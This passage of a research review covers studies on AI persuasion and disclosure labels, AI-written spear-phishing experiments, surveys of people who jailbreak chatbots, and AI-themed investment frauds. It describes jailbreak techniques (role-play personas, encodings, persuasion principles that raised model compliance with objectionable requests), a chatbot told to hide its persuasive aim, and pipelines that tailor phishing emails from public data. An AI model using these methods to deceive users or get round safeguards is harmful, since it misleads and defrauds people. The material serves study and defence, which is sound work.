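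Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that messages about public policies shifted readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the readers who saw a label saying that AI or a human wrote the message, 94.6% believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how much their views changed.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o talk with 955 people and argue against a conspiracy theory or other unsupported belief that each person held. The researchers told some people that they were talking to AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". People's confidence in their beliefs fell by an average of about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the drops did not differ significantly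 between the two groups.

The word "expert" did not convince everyone that the speaker was human. In their comments, 45% of the people in that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected AI did not change the result. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence the other way in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They conclude that chatbots change people's minds despite being perceived as AI, which implies that this perception makes chatbots less persuasive.

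### Revealing what a chatbot is for

Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether that information protects people from persuasion. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it and had instructions to hide its aim. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent label saying the chatbot was AI, and a third saw the same label, the chatbot's instructions and a warning that it would try to change their opinion.

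| What people saw | Average change in support for the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. The experiment shows that such a label is of little use on an obvious chatbot, but not what would happen if people learned that a partner they had taken for a person was AI.

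Warning people about the chatbot's purpose halved its influence. Those who saw the warning looked harder for flaws in the arguments and were more likely to feel that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, but they did not become significantly angrier. The warning disclosed several things, including that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, so people may have reacted to the secrecy as well as the attempt to persuade them.

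A fraudster will not provide this warning, so a third party such as a bank or messaging service would have to. The experiment also required participants to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot. Outside a study, a warning might protect people more because they could choose not to reply at all.

Other warnings have had mixed effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic chatbot, one that tells users what they want to hear. Simply labeling the chatbot as AI had no effect. Warnings about sycophancy made it seem less objective, but had little effect on how far people accepted its advice. These warnings described a general tendency, whereas the warning that halved persuasion named the exact opinion the chatbot would promote.

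Doubts about a chatbot's fairness can also make it seem less persuasive. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people whom researchers led to see a model as politically biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive after the stronger of two treatments. Their trust in chatbots in general fell by only 0.10 standard deviations.

### AI and professional fundraisers

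Most label experiments measure opinions, but fraud depends on getting people to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. After a text conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

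The experiment does not show whether knowing that they are dealing with AI protects people. The researchers did not tell participants what their partner was, and although some may have guessed, the researchers did not ask.

Research on opinions gives some reason to doubt that knowing they were talking to AI would protect people much. In two other experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which people again did not know whether their partner was AI, AI shifted views on policies by 13.9 points compared with an unrelated conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same fact-heavy style of persuasion on people who nearly all knew that they were talking to AI, and found a shift of 12.6 points. The issues, models and methods of comparison differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. People may also be more careful with money than with opinions, especially when they could lose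 more than £1.

The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But this fading may give little protection against fraud, because a scammer can take the money during the conversation or keep the conversation going.

### Why the chatbots succeed

A chatbot may influence people because they believe it is human, because they believe it is competent or kind, or because its writing is persuasive whatever they believe about it. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, seeming human was not what made the AI persuasive. The researchers made some AI systems write short messages at the speed of a human debater, with replies averaging 55 words instead of 294. People rated these systems as 7.5 points more humanlike out of 100, but the systems shifted opinions by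 4.2 points less.

The slower systems also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. False claims could persuade people too, and people's sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

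This supports the explanation based on content, but does not rule out beliefs about competence. A partner who produces 37 facts may persuade people because of the facts themselves, or because someone who knows so much seems credible. The researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from the length and speed of the messages. People who talked to the slower systems rated the arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less.

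There is clearer evidence that beliefs about a chatbot's motives matter, because experiments have changed those beliefs directly. Telling people that a chatbot was meant to change their minds halved its effect, even though its instructions stayed the same. This fits the idea from persuasion research that a source must seem honest as well as knowledgeable. It may also explain why the reciprocal chatbot succeeded, since it gave people little reason to suspect its motives.

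A romance scam probably depends on the victim believing that the partner is human, because the scammer offers a human relationship. But Gressel and colleagues presented both partners as people, so this belief cannot explain why participants trusted the AI more. Participants' comments suggest that its constant attention and kindness mattered. A companion that is openly an AI could offer both. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues and Kleinert and colleagues, people confided in AI or grew closer to it when they knew what it was, so a scam that used such a companion might still work.

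## Phishing experiments with messages written by AI

Phishing emails written by AI can get many people to click, especially when each email is tailored to its recipient. But researchers did not tell recipients that AI had written the emails or change what they believed about AI, so the click rates measure how convincing the messages were, not the effect of those beliefs.

### Four kinds of email and 101 people

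In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 people recruited around universities. Participants gave their university and field of work, and expected "targeted marketing emails". The researchers waited until afterwards to mention phishing or say that they had recorded clicks. An ethics board had approved this deception.

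Each participant received one of four kinds of email. The control email, adapted from real spam, advertised a research workshop. The human experts' email invited everyone in its group to join a research project, supposedly run by a well-known academic, and gave a deadline. For the third group, an AI system gathered public information about each person and wrote an individual email using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but the researchers could correct them before they were sent. They changed the text of about half, usually by only a few words.

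| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The intervals use the Wilson method, which suits small groups. All three targeted emails clearly did better than the control, but the study had too few people to show that AI matched the experts. Either could be better by more than 25 percentage points.

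The AI emails also differed from the control in topic, supposed sender, persuasive technique and personal detail, so the gap in click rates doesn't show that AI authorship made the difference. The experts wrote their email without AI and tailored it only loosely to its readers, yet it got the same click rate as the AI emails.

Of the participants who commented, about 40% in the two AI groups said that personal detail had made them trust the email more, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender.

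In the expert group, a formatting error turned a long block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues suggest that a mistake may make an email seem more human and therefore more trustworthy. They also point out that a larger link is easier to notice, and that the difference could be due to chance. Nobody asked recipients whether the error had made them think a person wrote the email.

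*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), a similar study the team ran in 2023, tested four methods of writing phishing emails, including GPT-4, on 112 participants. Click rates reached 44% for AI-written emails and 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological manipulation. AI seems to have narrowed the gap by the second study, but the two studies used different emails and participants. The second study's results were public by November 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

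### How 54% became a general figure

News reports often give 54% as the click rate for AI phishing in general. In a summary of its 2025 security findings, Microsoft compared this rate with 12% for "standard attempts" and called the difference a 4.5-fold increase. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* and SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeated both percentages.

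The 54% and 12% click rates almost certainly come from the 101-person study. Both match its results, and Microsoft (2025) cites the study's preprint in its *Digital Defense Report* as the source of a related estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The 54% therefore means that 14 of 26 people clicked, and the 12% that three of another 26 did. The ratio between the two rates has a rough 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 14.

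PC Gamer's full headline contrasts AI phishing with "human ones", but the human experts in the study also achieved 54%. The 4.5 figure comes from comparing tailored emails with ordinary spam.

### An experiment on 7,700 university employees

A much larger study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), found lower click rates. The researchers sent one email to each of 7,741 employees of a German university. They compared personalised and generic emails, each written by either AI or a person.

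Language models wrote the personalised AI emails by summarising web search results about each recipient and then composing a message to suit, such as a conference invitation. A senior researcher wrote the personalised human emails, spending seven minutes on each. The generic AI email invited staff to take a survey about communication at the university, and the generic human one asked them to reset a password.

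| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper's click rate of 10.0% for the personalised AI emails is based on the number sent. Its rates for the other three kinds, and all the rates in the table, are based on the number delivered.

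In the study by Czybik and colleagues, personalised phishing emails written by a person worked much better than those written by AI, unlike in the study by Heiding and colleagues. One likely reason is that Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately, whereas Heiding and colleagues used a leading commercial model. But only one person wrote the human emails, and another writer might have done worse.

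AI was far cheaper, at about three cents per email. At the click rates above, each click cost about 29 cents with AI, while an expert spent about 29 minutes per click. An attacker who wants to reach thousands of people may therefore prefer AI even if it writes less convincing emails.

### Consent and prior warning

The employees did not consent individually and could not withdraw. The experiment was part of the university's compulsory phishing training, which its administration and staff council had approved. Data protection officers reviewed the plans. Czybik and colleagues checked every personalised email and removed four. They recorded clicks anonymously so that nobody could be punished. This also meant that they could not remove one person's data afterwards.

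Everyone received notice of the training a week before the first emails, but not the exact dates. This probably reduced clicks, since people who received no notice clicked more in an earlier experiment that Czybik and colleagues cite. The volunteers in the smaller study had instead agreed to receive emails tailored to them, which may have made them more likely to click. These differences make it unwise to treat 10% and 54% as estimates of the same thing.

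### Did personalisation almost triple the click rate?

The paper's abstract says that AI personalisation almost tripled clicks. *AI Goes Phishing*, a news page from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, says it multiplied them by 2.4. The reason for the difference is in the paper's tables.

| Comparison | Personalised | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All personalised emails, including those by a person, against all generic ones | 10.8% | 3.9% | 2.7 |
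| Personalised AI emails, as a share of those sent, against the generic human email | 10.0% | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Personalised AI emails against generic ones, only among people with public information | 10.4% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

The first row gives the abstract's figure and the second matches BIFOLD's. Both rows compare different kinds of employees, because the researchers could personalise emails only for the roughly 4,000 with public information online, and most of the generic emails went to employees without any. Employees without public information clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails they received, perhaps because more of their accounts were inactive, while those with it clicked on 5.9%.

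The last row is the fairest comparison, because the researchers randomly chose which employees with public information would get a generic email. It suggests that personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5). But this estimate also includes the effect of topic, since a conference invitation may be more tempting than a survey or a password reset.

Personalisation helped least for the employees with the most information available about them. Among the third of these employees with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on the personalised AI emails and 5.5% on the generic ones. Among the rest, 12.4% clicked on the personalised emails and 6.0% on the generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the models reused fewer concrete details when they had more information, which may have made the emails vaguer. People with a large online presence may also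 be more used to unsolicited invitations.

### What a click says about belief

Someone who clicks on a personal email may think no machine could have written it, may know that AI could have and find it plausible anyway, or may never wonder who wrote it.

The two generic emails come closest to isolating the effect of AI authorship. Their click rates were nearly the same, but the emails differed in topic as well as authorship.

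Czybik and colleagues offered a questionnaire to people who clicked, but only 19 completed it. The questions covered how plausible and personal the email had seemed and why people had clicked, but not who or what they thought had written it.

Other evidence suggests that personal detail works by lowering suspicion. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than phishing emails collected by an industry group. Among the 35 AI-written emails, those that seemed more personal tended to arouse less suspicion (correlation of −0.49). This is consistent with people treating personal knowledge as a sign of a genuine sender, but it doesn't show that they think AI lacks such knowledge.

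### Recognising messages written by AI

Beliefs about AI authorship could protect people only if they could tell which messages AI had written. Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could do this with text messages in *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*. Volunteers supplied details about their jobs, hobbies and social media posts. GPT-4 and students trained in phishing then wrote messages from the same instructions.

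Each of 25 volunteers ranked 12 printed messages, half written by AI and half by students, from most to least likely to make them click. They then marked the point in the ranking below which they would not click. They said they would click on 28% of the AI's messages and 21% of the students', but the difference was not significant. The subject of the message mattered more. Volunteers said they would click on 38% of messages about work and less than 20% of those about hobbies or social media.

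After participants had ranked the messages, the researchers told them that AI had written at least one and asked which. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They attributed 78 of the 150 AI messages to AI, but also 72 of the 150 human ones. Because they ranked the messages before hearing about AI, the experiment doesn't show whether suspecting AI would have made them less willing to click.

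Refusing every message that seems to come from AI would therefore be a poor defence. Suppose someone receives 1,000 emails, of which 10 are phishing, all written by AI, and that AI also wrote half of the honest ones. If she spotted AI as well as these participants did, she would refuse about five of the 10 phishing emails and 495 of the 990 honest ones.

People did slightly better in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation, recognising AI-written text 58% of the time. But when the AI-written text was legitimate, they recognised its origin only 45% of the time, which suggests that some people equate "false" with "written by AI". Participants who knew more about fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate.

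People seem to have some sense of when they have correctly judged whether an email is honest. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants classified workplace emails as phishing or legitimate and rated their confidence. They were more confident when they were right, for both kinds of email. Someone who feels unsure about an email may therefore have good reason to check it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

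Such tests probably overstate how well people detect phishing at work, because participants know to look for something. Heiding and colleagues cite research showing that people pay closer attention when asked to find something suspicious than when reading email on an ordinary day. Participants in Gressel and colleagues' study likewise identified their AI chat partner only after learning that one of their partners was AI.

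### Labels, warnings and training

People tend to trust a text less when they think AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust, even among people who already suspected it. It also cites evidence that people penalise AI-written text mainly where they believe that only some of the content comes from AI, as they would in an inbox.

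*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) separated the effect of the source label from the effect of the text. Participants read health information written by a person or by AI, with a label that sometimes named the wrong source.

| Average trust score | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Written by AI | 3.92 | 3.78 |

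People trusted AI text most when they thought a person had written it, and recipients of AI phishing are likely to think so too. The AI label lowered trust by only about 0.1 points, less than the 0.2 points that AI writing added. Trust scores may also be a poor guide to whether people will click, since AI labels in the persuasion experiments changed people's opinions of a message more than its influence on them.

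In practice, defenders have to rely on warnings and training instead of labels. Czybik and colleagues describe the evidence on ordinary phishing training as mixed. Their generic password email got fewer clicks (4.1%) than two similar emails the university had sent in 2024 (5.3% and 7.0%), which could mean staff had learned to recognise the format. But the researchers note that holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop.

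A single warning may not protect people from a longer deception. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), 30 people who received one warning during a simulated scam were not significantly more suspicious than people who received none. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and it tested a warning about fraud, not information about what AI can do.

Training can also make people more suspicious of everything, which would reduce clicks on phishing and honest emails alike. A way to detect this comes from *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a study of images. It used a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which compares how often people say "AI" when the image is AI-generated with how often they say it when the image is real:

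*d′ = z(share of AI images called AI) − z(share of real images called AI)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into the matching point on a normal curve. A person who cannot tell the two kinds of message apart has a *d′* of 0, and someone who is right about 69% of the time on both kinds has a *d′* of about 1. The analysts' *d′* rose by 0.36 after training, while their general tendency to answer "AI" did not change significantly. Participants in the text-message study had a *d′* of only about 0.1.

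### An experiment to test belief

Researchers could test whether beliefs about AI affect who falls for phishing by adding one step to the university experiment. Before the emails go out, a random half of the staff would read that criminals now use AI to research people and write them personalised messages for a few cents each. The other half would read that criminals do this by hand, which takes several minutes per victim. Both texts are true, and both warn about personalised fraud, so a difference in clicks would be hard to attribute to being warned.

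The two texts should give people different views of how likely an ordinary employee is to receive a personalised phishing email. A short survey of some staff from each group could check this. Everyone would then receive a phishing email, either personalised or generic, and later a legitimate email with a link.

If people are vulnerable because they underestimate AI, the text about AI should reduce clicks on personalised phishing more than on generic phishing. Equal reductions for both would suggest that the text had only made people more cautious, and fewer clicks on the legitimate email would show that this caution also led people to avoid genuine messages. Researchers could count clicks by group without identifying anyone, so the staff council's demand for anonymity need not prevent the experiment.

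The experiment would have to be large. If the text about AI reduced clicks on personalised emails from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 6,400 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing this effect with the effect on generic emails would take many more people, so several employers would probably have to take part.

A simulated inbox would need fewer people, because each participant could judge dozens of emails. Researchers could also label the same email as written by AI or by a person, as in the health study, and ask participants what they believed. But participants would know they were being tested and would risk nothing by clicking, so researchers would still need to check the results against behaviour at work.

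## Studies of people who try to jailbreak chatbots

People who try to jailbreak chatbots mostly say they do it out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. Many use methods that seem to treat the chatbot as a person, such as giving it a character to play. This is weak evidence that they think the chatbot has a humanlike mind, because they may be copying a prompt that worked for someone else.

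### How many users try, and why

In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 adults in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About a quarter said they had tried to get around a chatbot's refusal to answer. Most had never been refused, but of the 351 who had, 231 (66%) had tried at least once.

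Those 231 people could give more than one reason. Slightly more than half said they had wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, about as many had done it for entertainment, and about as many had wanted specific information. The definition of jailbreaking was broad and included people who reworded a harmless request. One participant was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent question.

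People who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to have tried jailbreaking one. Women were less likely, making up 26% of those who had tried but 42% of the sample. However, neither trait was a significant predictor when the researchers analysed several characteristics together. Grosse and Ebert did not ask people how intelligent they thought chatbots were or whether chatbots could feel, so the survey cannot link jailbreaking to either belief.

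Interviews give more detail about a much smaller and more committed group. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a demon and bind it*, 2025). They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, a professional security tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

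Most participants attacked models for fun, and many mentioned curiosity or worries about the harm models might do. Some did it for a living or hoped to, and many enjoyed the attention their discoveries got on social media. One participant feared that more powerful AI could kill everyone and wanted the public to see how easily a clever opponent could defeat a model's safeguards. In this case, the attacks were motivated by beliefs about what future AI systems might do and how poorly companies controlled current ones.

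When people attack a model out of curiosity about what it can do, it is harder to tell whether their beliefs about it led to the attack. They have not yet made up their minds, and the attack may shape their opinion of the model instead of resulting from it.

None of the 28 interviewees said they wanted to do harm, but people who did would have had little reason to volunteer, and the researchers had looked for people who shared their methods openly. The researchers did not seek out anyone who had decided against attacking a chatbot, so the interviews also cannot show whether guilt holds people back, as it may hold back some people who could exploit a machine in a game.

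### How attackers picture the model

Inie and colleagues noted the metaphors participants used for the model. The most common was a fortress, with walls to get round or guards to slip past. The second most common was an object that the attacker could push in some direction or back into a corner. Participants also described the model as a vehicle, a landscape, a material they could bend and a cake with morality baked into it. Only two of the eight metaphors, a deity and a captive or servant, clearly imply that the model has a will of its own.

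Even these metaphors may not be sincere. One participant liked to call prompts "spells" and models "demons", and said the joke helped people avoid "believing your own hype" about what the models could do. Inexperience does not seem to explain the magical language, since Inie told PsyPost that the more senior interviewees were more likely to use it (Dolan, 2025, *LLM red teamers*).

The researchers also catalogued 35 techniques and grouped them into 12 strategies. Their descriptions allow a rough division by whether the attacker treats the model as a person or as a machine, though the researchers did not sort the techniques this way themselves.

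| How the attacker treats the model | Kinds of technique | Number |
|---|---|---|
| As a machine | Code and encodings, inserted commands, changed settings, repeated tries | 13 |
| As a person | Persuasion, misdirection, leading questions | 5 |
| Could be either | Fiction and role play, changes of writing style, asking the model for ideas | 17 |

The result depends on how one counts the ten techniques that use fiction or role play. If they are all counted as treating the model as a person, the person group grows to 15 and outnumbers the machine group. The table also counts each technique once, however many people used it, so it doesn't show which approach was more common. Many of the techniques had stopped working on popular models by the time the study came out.

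One participant used both approaches. They wrote instructions as if for a diligent person with a high-school education who was not allowed to ask questions, and also used a programming format to get round the model's limitations.

This participant also wrote to the model formally, like a professor setting an assignment, because badly written questions tend to get bad answers in the internet text that models learn from. An observer who saw only the prompt might wrongly think the participant was trying to impress someone.

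### Novices and experts

Interviews with active jailbreakers cannot show what beginners do. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people who had used ChatGPT before to get GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story. Half were "novices", who had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 out of 10 or lower, and half were "experts", who had rated it higher. Participants had unlimited attempts. Half of each group could also ask ChatGPT for help with their prompts, but this did not significantly affect their success.

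According to the paper's abstract, people often succeeded "regardless of their expertise". Many novices did succeed, but some failed every time, and experts tended to succeed more often and get more detailed stories. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the comparison may partly reflect differences in confidence.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the fake story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. The model refused all of these requests. Yu and colleagues think fewer experts asked because they knew the restrictions better. The relevant belief was about what the model would refuse, which is much more specific than a belief about how intelligent it is.

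Most experts (41 of 46) imitated jailbreak prompts they already knew, often reusing their keywords and character names. Novices came up with similar but more varied approaches by themselves, even though the researchers had not shown anyone an example. Copying therefore can't explain every prompt that uses a character or a cover story, but some novices may have seen such prompts before.

After the attempts, 33 of the 92 participants said they were astonished that a model that seemed secure could be manipulated, and eight said they trusted it less. People similarly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. If a survey found that jailbreakers trust chatbots less than other users do, jailbreaking could have caused their distrust.

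GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the participants' success is a poor guide to how easily a beginner could jailbreak a current model. The habits they showed, such as asking directly first, may have changed less.

People without expertise can also struggle to get a chatbot to do things it is allowed to do. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people who were not AI experts design a chatbot by writing instructions for it in a prototype tool. Participants tried ideas as they occurred to them instead of testing them systematically. They also generalised too readily and expected the model to respond to instructions as a person would, and both habits made their prompts worse.

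This is evidence that people's expectations from human conversation affect what they type, but it does not show that participants thought the model had a mind. As Nass and Moon argued, people can apply social habits to computers without believing that, and someone who has only ever given instructions to people may have no other habits to draw on. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied ordinary instructions, so their findings apply to jailbreaks only by analogy. A novice attacker might write a less effective prompt because they expect the chatbot to take a hint, as a person would.

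### Where persona framings come from

Prompts shared online show which approaches spread. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on forums, chat servers and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts. Of these, 79% shared only one prompt, while 28 accounts kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days.

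The researchers grouped the prompts by text similarity into 131 families of near-copies. The earliest and most widely spread of the large families told ChatGPT to play a character exempt from OpenAI's rules. The first of these prompts appeared on Reddit in January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later.

Most jailbreak prompts in the collection were also close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games and stories, which often asked ChatGPT to play a character. This similarity suggests that jailbreak prompts commonly asked it to play a character too, but does not show what share did.

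The resemblance also shows that role play is a normal way to use a chatbot. One set of ordinary prompts in the collection gave the model roles such as a translator, a storyteller and a Linux terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). Someone who tells a chatbot to act as a terminal is not attributing a human mind to the role. Some jailbreak personas aren't human either, such as those for which experts in the study by Yu and colleagues borrowed the names of fictional AI systems.

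There is good evidence that people copied prompts that worked. Families with at least nine prompts lasted an average of 208 days and appeared on seven sources, compared with 42 days and two sources for smaller families. Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread and adapted effective prompts and dropped the rest. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a website where users voted on whether each jailbreak prompt worked, and the prompts with the most net votes appeared at the top. If the top prompt contained a persona, a visitor who copied it would use that persona whatever she thought of the chatbot.

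Because attackers can copy well-known methods, using a persona is weak evidence that an attacker thinks the chatbot has a humanlike mind. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30 of 100 attackers hold this belief, and that 24 of them (80%) use a persona. Of the other 70, 42 (60%) also use one because it is the best-known method. Only 24 of the 66 persona users would then hold the belief, so learning that an attacker used a persona would raise the estimated chance that she holds it from 30% to just 36%.

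If nobody copied, and only 14 of the 70 sceptics (20%) thought of using a persona, the same observation would raise the chance to 63% (24 of 38). A persona that someone invents is therefore better evidence than one copied from a website. But even people who invent personas may be attributing a mind to the model only playfully, in Shevlin's terms. One participant in the interviews by Inie and colleagues said that a fictional framing had worked because the model simply continued the text as if it were writing a book.

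### Changing what attackers believe

Interviews can show which motives exist and how attackers explain what they do. Collected prompts can show which framings spread and how long they last, but they leave out prompts that people did not share. Shen and colleagues found that, to avoid detection, some users of private chat servers asked others not to post their prompts publicly. Neither kind of evidence can show how the same attacker would have behaved with a different opinion of the model.

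None of these studies randomly assigned attackers to different beliefs about the target chatbot. Yu and colleagues came closest to an experiment, but they varied access to help from ChatGPT and compared people who already differed in knowledge.

In a harmless experiment, researchers could give everyone the same chatbot, which would help with an ordinary task but refuse to reveal a secret word. They would describe it to some people as highly intelligent and to others as simple. Within each group, they would tell some people that it can feel and the rest that it can't. Comparing the four groups would separate the effects of believing the chatbot is intelligent from the effects of believing it can feel. The researchers would record who tried to get the word, whether they used persuasion or technical tricks, and how long they kept trying.

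Participants would have to be free to ignore the secret. If the researchers paid everyone to find it, almost everyone would try, and beliefs could affect only how people tried and how long they kept trying. In the British survey, 66% of people who had met a refusal had tried to get round one. If one description led to the same 66% rate and another lowered it to 56%, the researchers would need about 370 people per description for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

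They would also have to check that people believed the descriptions. Attackers might be hard to convince, since they could judge the chatbot by its replies.

### Whether persuasion works on models

Attackers who treat a model as a person sometimes predict its responses correctly. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion from research on people, such as deference to authority. In 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, they made requests that the model was supposed to refuse. It complied with about 72% of requests that used one of the principles and 33% of similar requests that did not.

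The effect was much smaller in newer models. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. Persuasion raised compliance by 16 percentage points, from 35.3% to 51.3%, compared with about 39 points in the first study. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* calls the newer effects "markedly weaker".

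The two studies are not directly comparable, because the second also used more serious requests. In one of the first study's two kinds of request, the researchers only asked the model to insult them. For the second study, they chose requests that the models sometimes granted and sometimes refused in a trial run. The 35% and 51% therefore apply to borderline requests, and the models would probably have complied less often with clearly dangerous ones. None of the three models is among the leading models of late 2026.

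Thinking of the model as a person predicted the direction of the effect well. Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, significantly in 19. Thinking of the model this way was less useful for predicting the size of the effect, which ranged from about 7 to 36 percentage points depending on the principle. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the effects also depended heavily on the wording of each prompt.

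Expecting a chatbot to respond like a person can therefore help or mislead users, depending on the task. It helps them anticipate that persuasion can work, but it hindered novices who were writing ordinary instructions. Someone who has seen a plea succeed may also start to think of the chatbot as more humanlike. Neither study could test this, because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves and did not observe human attackers.

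Meincke and colleagues consider the most plausible explanation to be that models learn from text in which people defer to experts, return favours and stick to their commitments. Developers then train them further with feedback from people who reward polite and cooperative answers. A model could learn these patterns without feeling any respect or gratitude. The researchers themselves used persuasion in tens of thousands of conversations with models they described as lacking subjective experience.

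## Reported frauds and attacks that exploit belief in AI

Criminals have used AI's reputation to sell fake investments and spread malware, and some have themselves expected too much of AI. Reported cases show how these schemes work, but investigators usually infer what the victims believed about AI.

### Investments that promise returns from AI

In January 2024 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned that fraudsters were using public interest in AI to sell trading programs with very high or guaranteed returns. Its main example was Mirror Trading International, whose operator took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people over about three years. Customers could join with $100 in bitcoin and no trading experience. The company promised that a trading bot would earn them at least 10% a month, which compounds to more than 200% a year. It traded very little of the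 money and instead ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones.

The operator also created fake accounts and balances. Research on algorithm aversion suggests these may have kept customers from losing faith in the bot, but the operator of any Ponzi scheme has to hide losses, with or without a bot.

The CFTC describes the company's promises but does not say why people joined. Some may have trusted the bot, while others may have joined because a friend was earning referral bonuses. Customers also may not have thought of the bot as intelligent, since a trading bot can follow simple fixed rules.

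In a more recent case, reported by Robert Stone in *Backward Hat Capital* (2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleges that an Indianapolis firm promised investors an AI trading strategy that "always" returned at least 6% a month. The SEC also alleges that more than $250 million of investors' money went to earlier investors and more than $220 million to the founders.

Alleged frauds with other selling points have raised similar sums. *Never a losing day* (Romero, 2026) describes one based on currency trading. *SEC accuses crypto firm founder of running $425 million Ponzi scheme* (Romero, 2026) describes another based on liquidity pools, which are shared funds that people use to trade cryptocurrencies.

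| Scheme | Supposed source of profit | Promised return | Amount raised | Rough average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror Trading International | Trading bot | At least 10% a month | More than $1.7 billion | $74,000 per person |
| Backward Hat Capital | AI trading | At least 6% a month | About $560 million | $280,000 per investor |
| Cash FX Group | Currency trading | Up to 15% a week | More than $950 million | $2,400 per account |
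| Goliath Ventures | Liquidity pools | 10% a month | $425 million | $327,000 per investor |

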